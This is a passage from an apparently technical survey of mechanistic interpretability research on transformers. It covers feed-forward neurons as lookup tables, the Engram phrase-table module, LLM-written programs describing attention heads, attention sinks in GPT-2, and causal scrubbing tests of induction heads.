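Geva and colleagues looked for the patterns in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then described every pattern that at least three of the 25 shared.

They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved examples fit at least one of these patterns. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned the wording, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more concerned the topic, such as television shows.

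Of the 25 examples where one layer 5 neuron is most active, 21 end with the word "press", whether it refers to newspapers or to pushing a button. Two of the others end with "switched", one with "news" and one with "video game". The rule "the last word is 'press'" therefore describes the neuron well but not completely. These examples also reveal little about the neuron's weaker responses.

The outputs were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding to see which token it promotes most, then checked whether that token came next in the example that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never did. In the highest layers, it did for 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons therefore link a pattern directly to the token that follows it, but this test found no such link for most neurons. The lower layers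 may write information for later layers in a form that the unembedding cannot decode.

Many neurons also act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the token the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. This can easily happen because the layer adds up its neurons' outputs. If one neuron adds 3 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", and another adds 3 to "bird" and 2 to "dog", the layer promotes "dog" most.

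When a single neuron's prediction matched the layer's, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons.

The later paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that feed-forward neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as the features an autoencoder learns. If so, researchers can state rules for a feed-forward layer without training an autoencoder first. But a neuron with a recognisable topic can still lack a short and accurate rule.

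### A feed-forward layer restricted to a table

In a Transformer Program, each feed-forward layer is a lookup table by design. It reads $\ell$ variables and writes one new variable. If each variable it reads has $k$ possible values, the table has $k^{\ell}$ rows. Friedman and colleagues always used two variables:

| Values per variable | Rows for two variables |
|---|---|
| 8 (most of the small tasks) | 64 |
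| 16 (the bracket tasks) | 256 |
| 32 (marking names in news text) | 1,024 |
| 50,257 (all tokens of GPT-2) | about 2.5 billion |

During training, a small ordinary network computes the new variable from the two old ones. Afterwards, Friedman and colleagues run this network on every possible input and record the outputs in a table. The table therefore matches the network exactly, although nobody has looked at how the network computes those outputs.

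One of these tables helps check whether two kinds of brackets, ( ) and { }, are correctly nested. A first-layer head copies the previous token. The feed-forward layer then reads the current and previous tokens and sorts the pairs into four groups. One group, with the output 13, contains "(" followed by "}" and "{" followed by ")", which never occur in correctly nested text. A second-layer head looks for a 13 at other positions, so later positions also receive the information that the text is invalid.

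The number 13 is an arbitrary label for a new variable value that the feed-forward layer created and that a head in the next layer uses as a key.

Tables can also take counts as inputs, but the range of possible counts grows with depth. For texts of length 8, a head that counts matches can return any whole number from 0 to 8. A second-layer head that adds up such counts can return up to 64, so a table over two of these sums would need up to 4,225 rows.

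### What keeps a table readable

The number of rows is only an upper limit on how much there is to read. The two bracket variables each have 16 possible values, so the table has 256 rows, but there are only four different brackets, which form 16 pairs. The two pairs with the output 13 can be described together as an opening bracket directly before a closing bracket of the other kind.

Friedman and colleagues shorten their tables in two ways. They make the most common output the default, so the code lists only the exceptions, and they drop the duplicate when a layer has learned to read the same variable twice. This reduces one table in a counting program to a single condition, which returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise.

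A table of 2.5 billion rows can be described just as briefly if almost all its rows have the same output. The idealized "New York" neuron is such a table, with the same output in every row but one. The token–token table of head 7 in GPT-2 small has no such short description.

Grouping words into classes also makes a table smaller, as in the program that marks names. But the reader then has to work out what the classes mean, and when that isn't obvious, the smaller table may be no easier to understand than a larger one over words.

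An ordinary model has too few neurons to use a separate one for each token pair. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Most of the 2.5 billion possible pairs never occur, but common phrases still far outnumber the neurons. So the neurons have to either respond to whole groups of phrases or act in combinations.

### Neurons that detect tokens and phrases

Some neurons in large models follow very simple rules. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use the ReLU activation function. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, on over 5 million tokens of web text, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code.

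A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to at most five different tokens. It had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens was present, and these tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. Such a neuron follows the rule "fire if the current token is one of these", regardless of what came before.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, a small share of its neurons, since a single layer has over 35,000. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Each layer covers no more than about 1,500 tokens, but different layers cover mostly different tokens, so together they cover over 10,000.

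A token detector often promotes likely next tokens and suppresses the token that activated it. One neuron responds to "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it, and suppresses "weather" itself. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that activate them. A rule that mentions only the promoted words would miss this suppression. Voita and colleagues suggest that it removes the current token from the residual stream to make room for the next one.

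They found similar results for sequences of two and three tokens. Larger models have more specialised neurons, and each layer again covers mostly new sequences. It is harder to tell what condition these neurons detect. In American news text, "York" nearly always follows "New", so a neuron that detects only "York" would look like a detector for "New York". Separating the two rules would require texts where "York" appears without "New", such as "the Duke of York".

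Many other neurons in the early layers were never active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed inactive across 20 million tokens. They may be useless, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. In the second half of each model, almost every neuron was active at some point. Voita and colleagues think early layers have enough neurons to reserve some for particular words, while later layers handle too many finer shades of meaning to reserve neurons for each one.

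The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no inactive neurons and no similar specialisation. It applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before it, so a small design difference can determine whether neurons have simple rules.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depends on position and hardly at all on the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are each active in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all positions without redundancy. Voita and colleagues regard this as evidence against the key–value view, because Geva and colleagues had described keys as patterns in the text and values as predictions of the next token. It is evidence against that account of what the memories contain, but the key–value formula still applies, and a rule can have a range of positions as its condition.

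### Turning examples into a graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, extracted a description of every neuron in a six-layer model automatically and tested whether it predicts new cases. The model uses an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. For each neuron, the method starts from texts that activate it strongly:

1. Find the token where the neuron is most active, and keep only as much of the preceding text as it takes to reach half of that activation.
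2. Replace each remaining token with a blank to see which ones matter.
3. Exchange the important tokens for likely alternatives, which a second language model suggests, and keep the versions that still activate the neuron at least half as strongly.
4. Combine the results into a graph, in which unimportant tokens become wildcards.

Each path through the graph is a rule that specifies the current token and the tokens at particular positions before it. For example, the graph of one neuron in the fifth layer contains "category: reptiles" and "idae", an ending that occurs in the scientific names of animal families.

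Foote and colleagues had 20 strongly activating texts per neuron. They built the graph from ten of them and used the other ten to test it. The graph had to predict where the neuron's activation was above half of its maximum. They compared it with two lookup tables built from the same ten texts. One lists single tokens, and the other lists each token together with the five before it. The table gives averages for the first and last layers:

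| Layer | Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| first | table of single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| first | table of tokens with context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| last | graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| last | table of single tokens | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| last | table of tokens with context | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

In the first layer, the table with context was right 97% of the time when it predicted activity, but it found only 13% of the active tokens, because the same six tokens seldom appear again in a new text. The table of single tokens found most of the active tokens but also gave many false alarms. The graph did better overall because it keeps only the context that matters. With more than ten texts, the table with context would have found more active tokens, but still only those whose context had appeared in those texts.

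The graphs became much less accurate in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to broader ideas and depend on more context. The figures may also overstate how well the graphs work on ordinary text. All the test texts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, so the test doesn't measure how often a graph would wrongly predict activity in texts where the neuron is inactive.

Some graphs consist of separate parts. For example, one neuron responds to variations of a Dutch phrase, of the English phrase "a fun, over the top" and of a Swedish phrase. No single condition covers all three, so the neuron's description has to be a list of rules joined by "or".

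Another neuron appears to respond to many unrelated tokens, provided they belong to a repeated sequence. A table over tokens would need a row for every sequence that could be repeated, but the neuron needs only two rows if earlier heads supply a variable for "this sequence occurred before". The length of a table therefore depends on which variables it uses, and attention supplies many of the variables for a feed-forward layer. Foote and colleagues did not trace where this neuron gets its information.

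### N-gram rules for a whole model

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well rules about n-grams describe a model's predictions, without examining any heads or neurons. Each rule keeps some tokens of the context, drops others and replaces others with a wildcard. It then looks up what followed the resulting pattern in the training data:

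$$P(\text{next token } t) = \frac{\text{number of times the pattern is followed by } t}{\text{number of times the pattern occurs}}$$

For the context "the tired dog", one rule looks up all three words. Another drops "tired" and looks up "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard that matches any one word. With contexts of up to seven tokens, there are 378 different rules.

For each context, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The main experiments used a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written. With the best sets of rules, the chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token in 79% of cases, compared with 68% for Wikipedia text.

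These percentages do not show that the model follows the rules. Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and with hundreds of candidates, one will often be close. Nguyen calls the rules a description rather than an explanation because nothing determines in advance which rule will fit. A set of rules with a way to choose between them would be much stronger evidence, even if it agreed with the model less often.

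Agreement between copies of the model can help predict when a rule will fit. Nguyen trained five copies that differed only in the order of the training data. When the five made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually described them well, even if the context was rare in the training data. The rules often failed when the copies disagreed.

The rules also describe the whole model. A rule that keeps the last two tokens is consistent with a previous-token head followed by a pair neuron, and equally consistent with several other mechanisms. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that theorists have proved a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but that this doesn't show trained transformers rely on n-gram statistics.

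### Engram, a lookup table built into a model

If early layers use much of their computation to recognise common phrases, a model with a built-in phrase table should need less computation for that task. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with Engram, a module that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed with Peking University. The results below are the developers' own.

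At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and looks up a stored vector for each sequence. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which reduces the vocabulary by 23%. A table of all possible sequences would still be far too large, so a hash function assigns each sequence to a row of a smaller table. Different sequences can share a row, so Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length, each with its own hash function. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight.

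The stored vector $e$ depends only on the last few tokens, but the meaning of a phrase can depend on earlier text. Engram therefore multiplies its output by a gate between 0 and 1. Leaving out normalisation, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x \cdot (e\,W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and $d$ its width. This has the form of an attention score, with the context as the query and the phrase as the key. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate can close. In sample texts, it opened widely at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

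The main comparison was between two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same computation per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. The Engram model has 55 experts per layer instead of 72 and uses the parameters this saves for explicit lookup tables.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
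|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Smaller models performed best when the tables held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are not in use for a given token. At about 60%, they performed no better than models without tables, and larger shares made them worse. A table of short phrases can therefore replace only a limited part of what feed-forward layers do.

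When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in the finished model, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text. The model evidently stored much of its factual knowledge in the tables. Yet the model trained without Engram answered almost as many factual questions as the full model, so it must store similar knowledge elsewhere, probably in its experts. The 29% figure may exaggerate the role of the tables, because the rest of the model had never run without them.

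Other tests suggest that Engram does some of the work that early layers would otherwise do. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module helped most in layer 2, and helped less the deeper it was placed. It also helped less in layer 1, perhaps because the gate needs context from at least one round of attention. In the large model, layer 5 activations at the ends of names were most similar to activations from about layer 12 of the model without Engram.

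Cheng and colleagues illustrate this work with an example from earlier research on how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first two layers represent Wales the country. The activations represent the title "Princess of Wales" by layer 4, and Diana herself only in layer 6. Engram could supply the title from the last three words in one step, but it doesn't reach back to "Diana", so attention still has to bring in the name.

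The Engram model also did better at finding information in long texts, scoring 97.0% instead of 84.2% on a test that required finding several facts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables free attention from handling neighbouring words. This is plausible, since Engram reads the last three tokens directly and doesn't need a previous-token head to collect them. But they did not examine individual heads, so it is unknown whether the model has fewer previous-token heads or uses them differently. The experiments show that a table can do part of the job of early layers in ordinary models, but not that those layers work like a table.

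### Is every feed-forward layer a lookup table?

Any function with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a table. In GPT-2 small, a feed-forward layer takes 768 numbers as input. At 16 bits per number, there are $2^{12{,}288}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{3{,}699}$. A table with that many rows would describe the layer perfectly. Such a table exists for any layer, including an untrained one, so the claim that a layer "is a lookup table" is always true and by itself explains nothing about the layer.

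The claim becomes informative when it specifies which tokens the layer's output depends on. If the output depends only on the current and previous tokens, changing the token before them must leave it unchanged. We can test this even when the table is too large for anyone to read. Engram's tables contain 5.7 billion parameters, but we know that the fourth-last token has no effect on which rows the model looks up.

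A short description can predict the output for pairs not yet seen. Someone who has seen that "(" followed by "}" gives the output 13 can guess the output for "{" followed by ")" without looking it up. For an ordinary neuron, we could write a rule from half of the word pairs and test it on the other half. Even an accurate list of the first half would fail this test, much as the table with context missed most of the active tokens in new texts.

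Whether short descriptions exist depends partly on the data. A table of arbitrary facts has no shorter form, and phrases such as "New York City" are close to arbitrary. Some evidence suggests that transformers are not especially good at learning such tables. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* trained them on artificial languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, and they did worse than methods based on counting. Real text has more regularities, but a model still has to store its names and set phrases one by one.

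## Testing whether a head follows the proposed rule

A researcher who has written a rule for a head can check it on new text. A good match is a start, but it doesn't show that the model depends on where the head attends, or that the head follows this rule rather than a similar one. The full argument has four premises:

1. The rule reproduces the head's attention pattern on new text.
2. The model behaves the same when the rule determines the head's attention.
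3. The model behaves differently when a wrong rule does so.
4. No substantially different rule does as well.

If the model performs equally well whatever rule determines the head's attention, then its performing well under the proposed rule is no evidence that the head follows that rule. The tests also can't show which rule the head follows if two different rules pass all of them. The precision and recall of feature rules, like the 90% match that Huang and colleagues required of their programs, mainly measure whether a description predicts new cases.

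### Programs written by a language model

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write the rules. For each head, they recorded attention patterns on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed each with its token pair in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In the prompt, they asked for a Python function that takes any sentence and returns a table of attention weights whose rows sum to one.

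They then scored each function against the real attention patterns, showed the language model the cases where the function did best and worst, and asked for one revision. They put the better version in a library, which has one program for each of the 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Building the library took fewer than 4,000 attempts and cost about $150.

The functions can call a grammar parser, so their variables may include parts of speech and grammatical links between words. But they compute these variables from the text, not from the residual stream. A function that attends to the words the parser labels as verbs may predict a head's attention well even if the model stores nothing that corresponds to "verb".

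The published example prompt is for L0H1 in GPT-2 small, the head whose token–token table has a clear diagonal. The first sample sentence is '"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile', and each listed token puts at least 96% of its attention weight on itself. No token occurs twice in this sentence, so the rules "same token" and "current position" select the same positions, just as two other rules did on "a a a". The language model can tell the two rules apart only if other samples contain repeated tokens.

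### Measuring the overlap

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU). With $a_{ij}$ for the head's weights and $\hat a_{ij}$ for the program's, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head gives one token an attention weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, while the program predicts 1 and 0. Adding the smaller of the two values for each token gives 0.8, and adding the larger gives 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

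Because every row sums to one, the score equals $m/(2-m)$, where $m$ is the share of the program's attention weight that matches the head's. In the example, $m$ is 0.8. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the mean overlaps from the main text into approximate shares. Those means use the best-matching program in the library for each head.

| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, main text | Mean overlap, appendix | Weight in the right place |
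|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 82% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not given | 88% |

The abstract instead gives a median overlap "as high as 70%". A median can be lower than a mean, so this could be consistent with the other figures, but if 70% is the highest median of the three models, the better half of Llama-3B's heads must average at least 88% to bring the mean up to 79%. That seems inconsistent with the appendix, which describes the matches in Llama-3B as generally moderate. The appendix also gives lower means for the other two models, without explaining the difference. A cautious reading is that the mean overlap is between 60% and 80%. BERT's heads, which attend in both directions, were harder to match.

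A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the matching rule is wrong. For example, L14H26 in Llama 3 8B puts 51.6% of its weight on the previous position on average. A program that put all its weight there would score only about 0.35, even if every large weight were in the right place. A program can avoid this penalty by returning graded weights.

### Programs that fit other heads better

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%) and 703 of TinyLlama's 704 (99.9%), the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. If each head's best program were picked at random from those written for its model, about one head per model would get its own, so TinyLlama's result is no better than chance.

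The programs written for the heads themselves had a mean overlap of 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama, compared with 0.61 and 0.67 for the best programs. Hayes and colleagues infer that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. This is reasonable, since a program written for one head can also describe another correctly. But the gap also means that the examples in a prompt rarely led to a good description of the head they came from. Most of the fit in TinyLlama comes from searching a library, and a search through hundreds of candidates can turn up a program that captures only what many heads have in common.

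### The first position as an attention sink

Many heads put much of their attention on the first position, whatever the text contains there. Researchers call this an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured it in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. In layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average of 56.3% of their attention. If they had spread their attention evenly, it would have received about 3.4%.

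In GPT-2, the sink comes from the query bias, which adds a term to the score that depends only on the key. The first feed-forward layer turns the embedding of position 1 into a vector with a few very large coordinates. In most later heads, the key matrix turns this vector into a key that points in roughly the same direction as the query bias, so position 1 gets a high score from every query.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by changing one part of the model at a time:

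| Change | Attention on position 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 56.3% |
| remove the token embedding at position 1 | 56.1% |
| set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| give position 1 the position embedding of position 2 | 1.7% |
| disable the key matrices at the three largest coordinates | 36.7% |
| disable them at three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The sink therefore follows the first-position rule, whichever token comes first. Models that lack query biases, feed-forward layers or position embeddings also develop sinks, so the same attention pattern must arise in different ways in different architectures.

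A program can score well just by predicting an attention sink. Suppose a head attends to position 1 from nine out of ten positions, and to the subject of the sentence from the tenth. The program "always attend to position 1" puts 90% of the weight in the right place and scores 0.82, which is above the mean for all three causal models. But it misses the attention to the subject, which is all that distinguishes this head from other sink heads. A program that always attends to the subject would score about 0.05, although it contains the more informative half of the rule.

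Hayes and colleagues report that programs attending mainly to the first token match a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, and warn that this category may hide differences in attention to other tokens. Their baselines put the attention weight on random tokens, on one random position or evenly on all positions. No baseline always puts all the weight on the first token, so the mean overlaps don't show how much the programs add beyond that rule. One could measure this by excluding the first token from the comparison and rescaling the remaining weights.

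First-token programs are especially common in GPT-2's early layers, where the sink is weaker and the matches are generally worse. There, a first-token program may be the best match only because nothing else in the library fits better.

### Putting the program in the head's place

To test whether the programs preserve the models' behaviour, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' weights and ran the models. Each head still computes its values and multiplies them by its output matrix, so the test covers the query variable, the key variable and the matching rule, but not the value variable, which comes from the model.

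They replaced the heads with the highest overlap first. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%, or about 0.15 nats of extra loss per token. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the models showed no significant decline with up to 30–40% of their heads replaced. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so the standard error at an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a small decline.

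If a model still performs well after programs replace some of its heads, that is weak evidence for the programs unless wrong programs do worse. To test this, Hayes and colleagues sorted the programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic programs, and gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced 10% of the heads, so the models' performance clearly depends on where these heads attend.

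But this control is easy to beat, because deleting the same heads did much less damage than giving them a wrong program. A sink head probably adds little to the residual stream while it attends to position 1, much as an induction head adds almost nothing when it attends to the start marker. A wrong program makes the sink head attend elsewhere and write information that later layers don't normally receive from it. Much of the 1,000% may therefore reflect the harm from this unwanted output rather than the value of the right rule.

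Deletion is a stricter comparison, because a useful program should at least do better than no head at all. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs kept perplexity lower than deletion did for every share of heads tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On the benchmarks, the two methods gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama were replaced or deleted.

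Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads replaced first are largely sinks that the model can almost do without, and that the programs' advantage comes from the heads replaced later. The evidence supports this conclusion, but not their stronger claim that the programs almost completely capture what 30% to 40% of the heads do, since the model passes the same benchmark tests when many of those heads are deleted.

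The wrong programs also differ too much from the right ones to test the details of a rule. For a previous-token head, a useful wrong rule would be "two steps back" or "the most recent different token", and a syntactic program is much cruder than either. The categories also overlap more than Hayes and colleagues intended. They wanted the average patterns of any two categories to overlap by less than 0.4, but none of the three causal models met this condition. Some of the "wrong" programs may therefore have been nearly right, which makes the large rise in perplexity more striking but the categories less meaningful.

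Another useful control is an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper collects cases where interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing every method on such a network. The study of attention programs does not include this control. Attention in an untrained transformer is usually fairly even, so a program that spreads attention evenly would probably match many of its heads well.

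The same paper also describes overdetermination, where several pathways in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Removing one of them then changes little, although it was active in the original computation. So a head may have been active even if removing it has little effect, and replacing it with a program may do no harm even if the program is wrong.

### Testing a hypothesis by resampling

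*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, presents a method for testing which information a component uses. A hypothesis about a model specifies which inputs matter at each step, and the method replaces the rest with activations from randomly chosen texts. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should stay the same.

To test the claim that a head attends one step back regardless of the text, we can replace its attention pattern with one recorded on an unrelated text, while still having it copy tokens from the current text. The head should work equally well if the claim is true. If its attention depends on the tokens, the borrowed pattern will sometimes be wrong and the loss will rise.

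Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces activations with those from another text, to setting activations to zero or to their average. Setting them to zero tests whether the model can work without the component, but it may also put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. Resampled activations have the usual size and variation but carry no information about the right answer.

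The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The test texts are web pages, cut off after tokens for which induction is often useful. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of its two induction heads with their outputs on other texts raised the loss to 0.213. Each hypothesis is scored by the percentage of this 0.053 increase that it recovers.

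The first hypothesis is the usual account of induction. The queries and values of the induction heads come only from the token at their own position, and the keys come only from a previous-token head with a fixed pattern. Later versions allow more information through:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what other first-layer heads copy from the current or previous position | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
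| Uses the last three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three same-token heads unchanged | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats the same-token heads as if they attended only to the current position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first three percentages in each row come from testing the claims about queries, keys and values one at a time, and the last is close to their product. For the usual account, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$. Errors in the parts of an explanation therefore compound, and three claims that each recover 90% would together recover only about 73%.

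The low figure for queries shows that the induction heads do not look up only the current token. They do better with access to three tokens, which fits earlier suggestions that they match more than one. Redwood Research asked some of the researchers who first described induction heads to guess the result for the usual account, and their guesses were roughly right, so they already regarded the simple rule as incomplete.

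A hypothesis can recover a higher percentage and still explain less. The one that recovers 91% leaves four first-layer heads unchanged, so it doesn't specify how they attend. A hypothesis that allowed everything to matter would recover 100% without explaining anything. Redwood Research therefore preferred the next version, which recovers 86% but describes three of these heads by a simple rule.

### Where the previous-token rule broke down

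The test of the keys checks the previous-token rule directly, because it uses an attention pattern from another text and lets through only what the head copies from one step back. Some of the missing 21% comes from other heads. The rest comes from exceptions to the rule, and these depend on the tokens:

- After "a" or "an", the head tends to attend two steps back.
- From a full stop or "to", it puts more weight than usual on the current token.
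- In "I've", where the tokenizer had split the apostrophe into two pieces, "ve" skips both and attends to "I".

To include some of these cases, Redwood Research sorted positions into typical and atypical. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop. The test then borrowed attention only from positions of the same kind, which raised the figure for keys from 91% to 94%. The two classes are still too coarse, since the head behaves differently after "a" and at "to", and Redwood Research calls this hypothesis clearly somewhat wrong.

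The same-token heads have the opposite problem, because a description can get their attention pattern wrong and still be right about what they write. One of them attends from the last " Democratic" in a text to that token and every earlier " Democratic". In this model, position affects the queries and keys but not the values, so all copies of the word have the same value in the first layer. The head's output is therefore the same as if it had attended only to the current position. A program with the rule "current position" would have a low overlap with this head on such a text, but replacing the head with it would change nothing.

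### How much a failed or passed test proves

Causal scrubbing can pass a false hypothesis. It can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "previous token" and "most recent different token" in texts without doubled tokens. It can also score an incomplete hypothesis too highly. Some models have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. These components only worsen the model's predictions on texts where the rule of thumb works, so a hypothesis that leaves them out may recover more of the loss than it should.

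Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model, and that researchers should instead judge such methods by their success on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of small models for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

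How accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. One that recovers 35% of the loss is too inaccurate to predict an induction head's behaviour on arbitrary text, but it may still identify the right components to examine, since every later version of the explanation includes the previous-token head and the current token.

### When several rules fit equally well

Even in a small network, many explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. They listed every part of the network that could do the task alone and found 85 such circuits. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways.

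They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that, when altered, had the same effect as altering the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. Larger networks had more valid explanations, while training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

An XOR task has only four basic inputs, so it excludes few explanations. A rule proposed for a head in a language model has to match the head's behavior on far more varied text, which should exclude many more alternatives. That advantage is lost if all the test texts are alike, such as simple stories with few repeated words. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation solves the problem, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a quite different algorithm.

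Two rules that pass the same tests may be the same rule in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. If a description only has to specify where a head attends and what it copies, the previous-position rule and its ALTA version are equivalent except at the first position. They are not equivalent if the description also includes ALTA's stored index, because a RoPE head can attend one step back without that index. Sun and Toneva accept that equivalence depends on the chosen level of detail.

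They also propose a way to compare two models without first finding a rule for either. They change parts of each model that don't matter for the task, which produces variants with the same interpretation. Then they check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if neither the variant nor the other model is systematically closer.

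Sun and Toneva first tried this on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each program. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure distinguished two methods that give the same answers.

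On the task with names, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. These comparisons involve whole models on one task, so we can't use them to tell which of two rules a single head follows.

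## Heads with several rules and rules spread over several heads

A head may follow unrelated rules on different kinds of text, and several heads may carry out one rule together. The phrase "the rule of this head" leaves out both possibilities. The programs that fitted other heads better than the heads they were written for suggest that heads and rules don't correspond one to one.

### What makes a head a unit

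Each head has its own softmax, so a high score for one position takes weight away from other positions in that head but not from positions in other heads. Each head also adds its own output to the residual stream, so researchers can remove one head and leave the rest running. Many heads keep a recognisable role when the text changes.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this last point on the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences with names. In the original sentences, only the wrong answer occurs twice. They added a clause that repeats the right answer too, such as "Mary was happy", just before the part in which John gives someone a drink. A method that rules out repeated names should fail here, but GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" at odds of about 8 to 1. Another version mentions "Mary" three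 times. The table gives the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

| Sentences | Full model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
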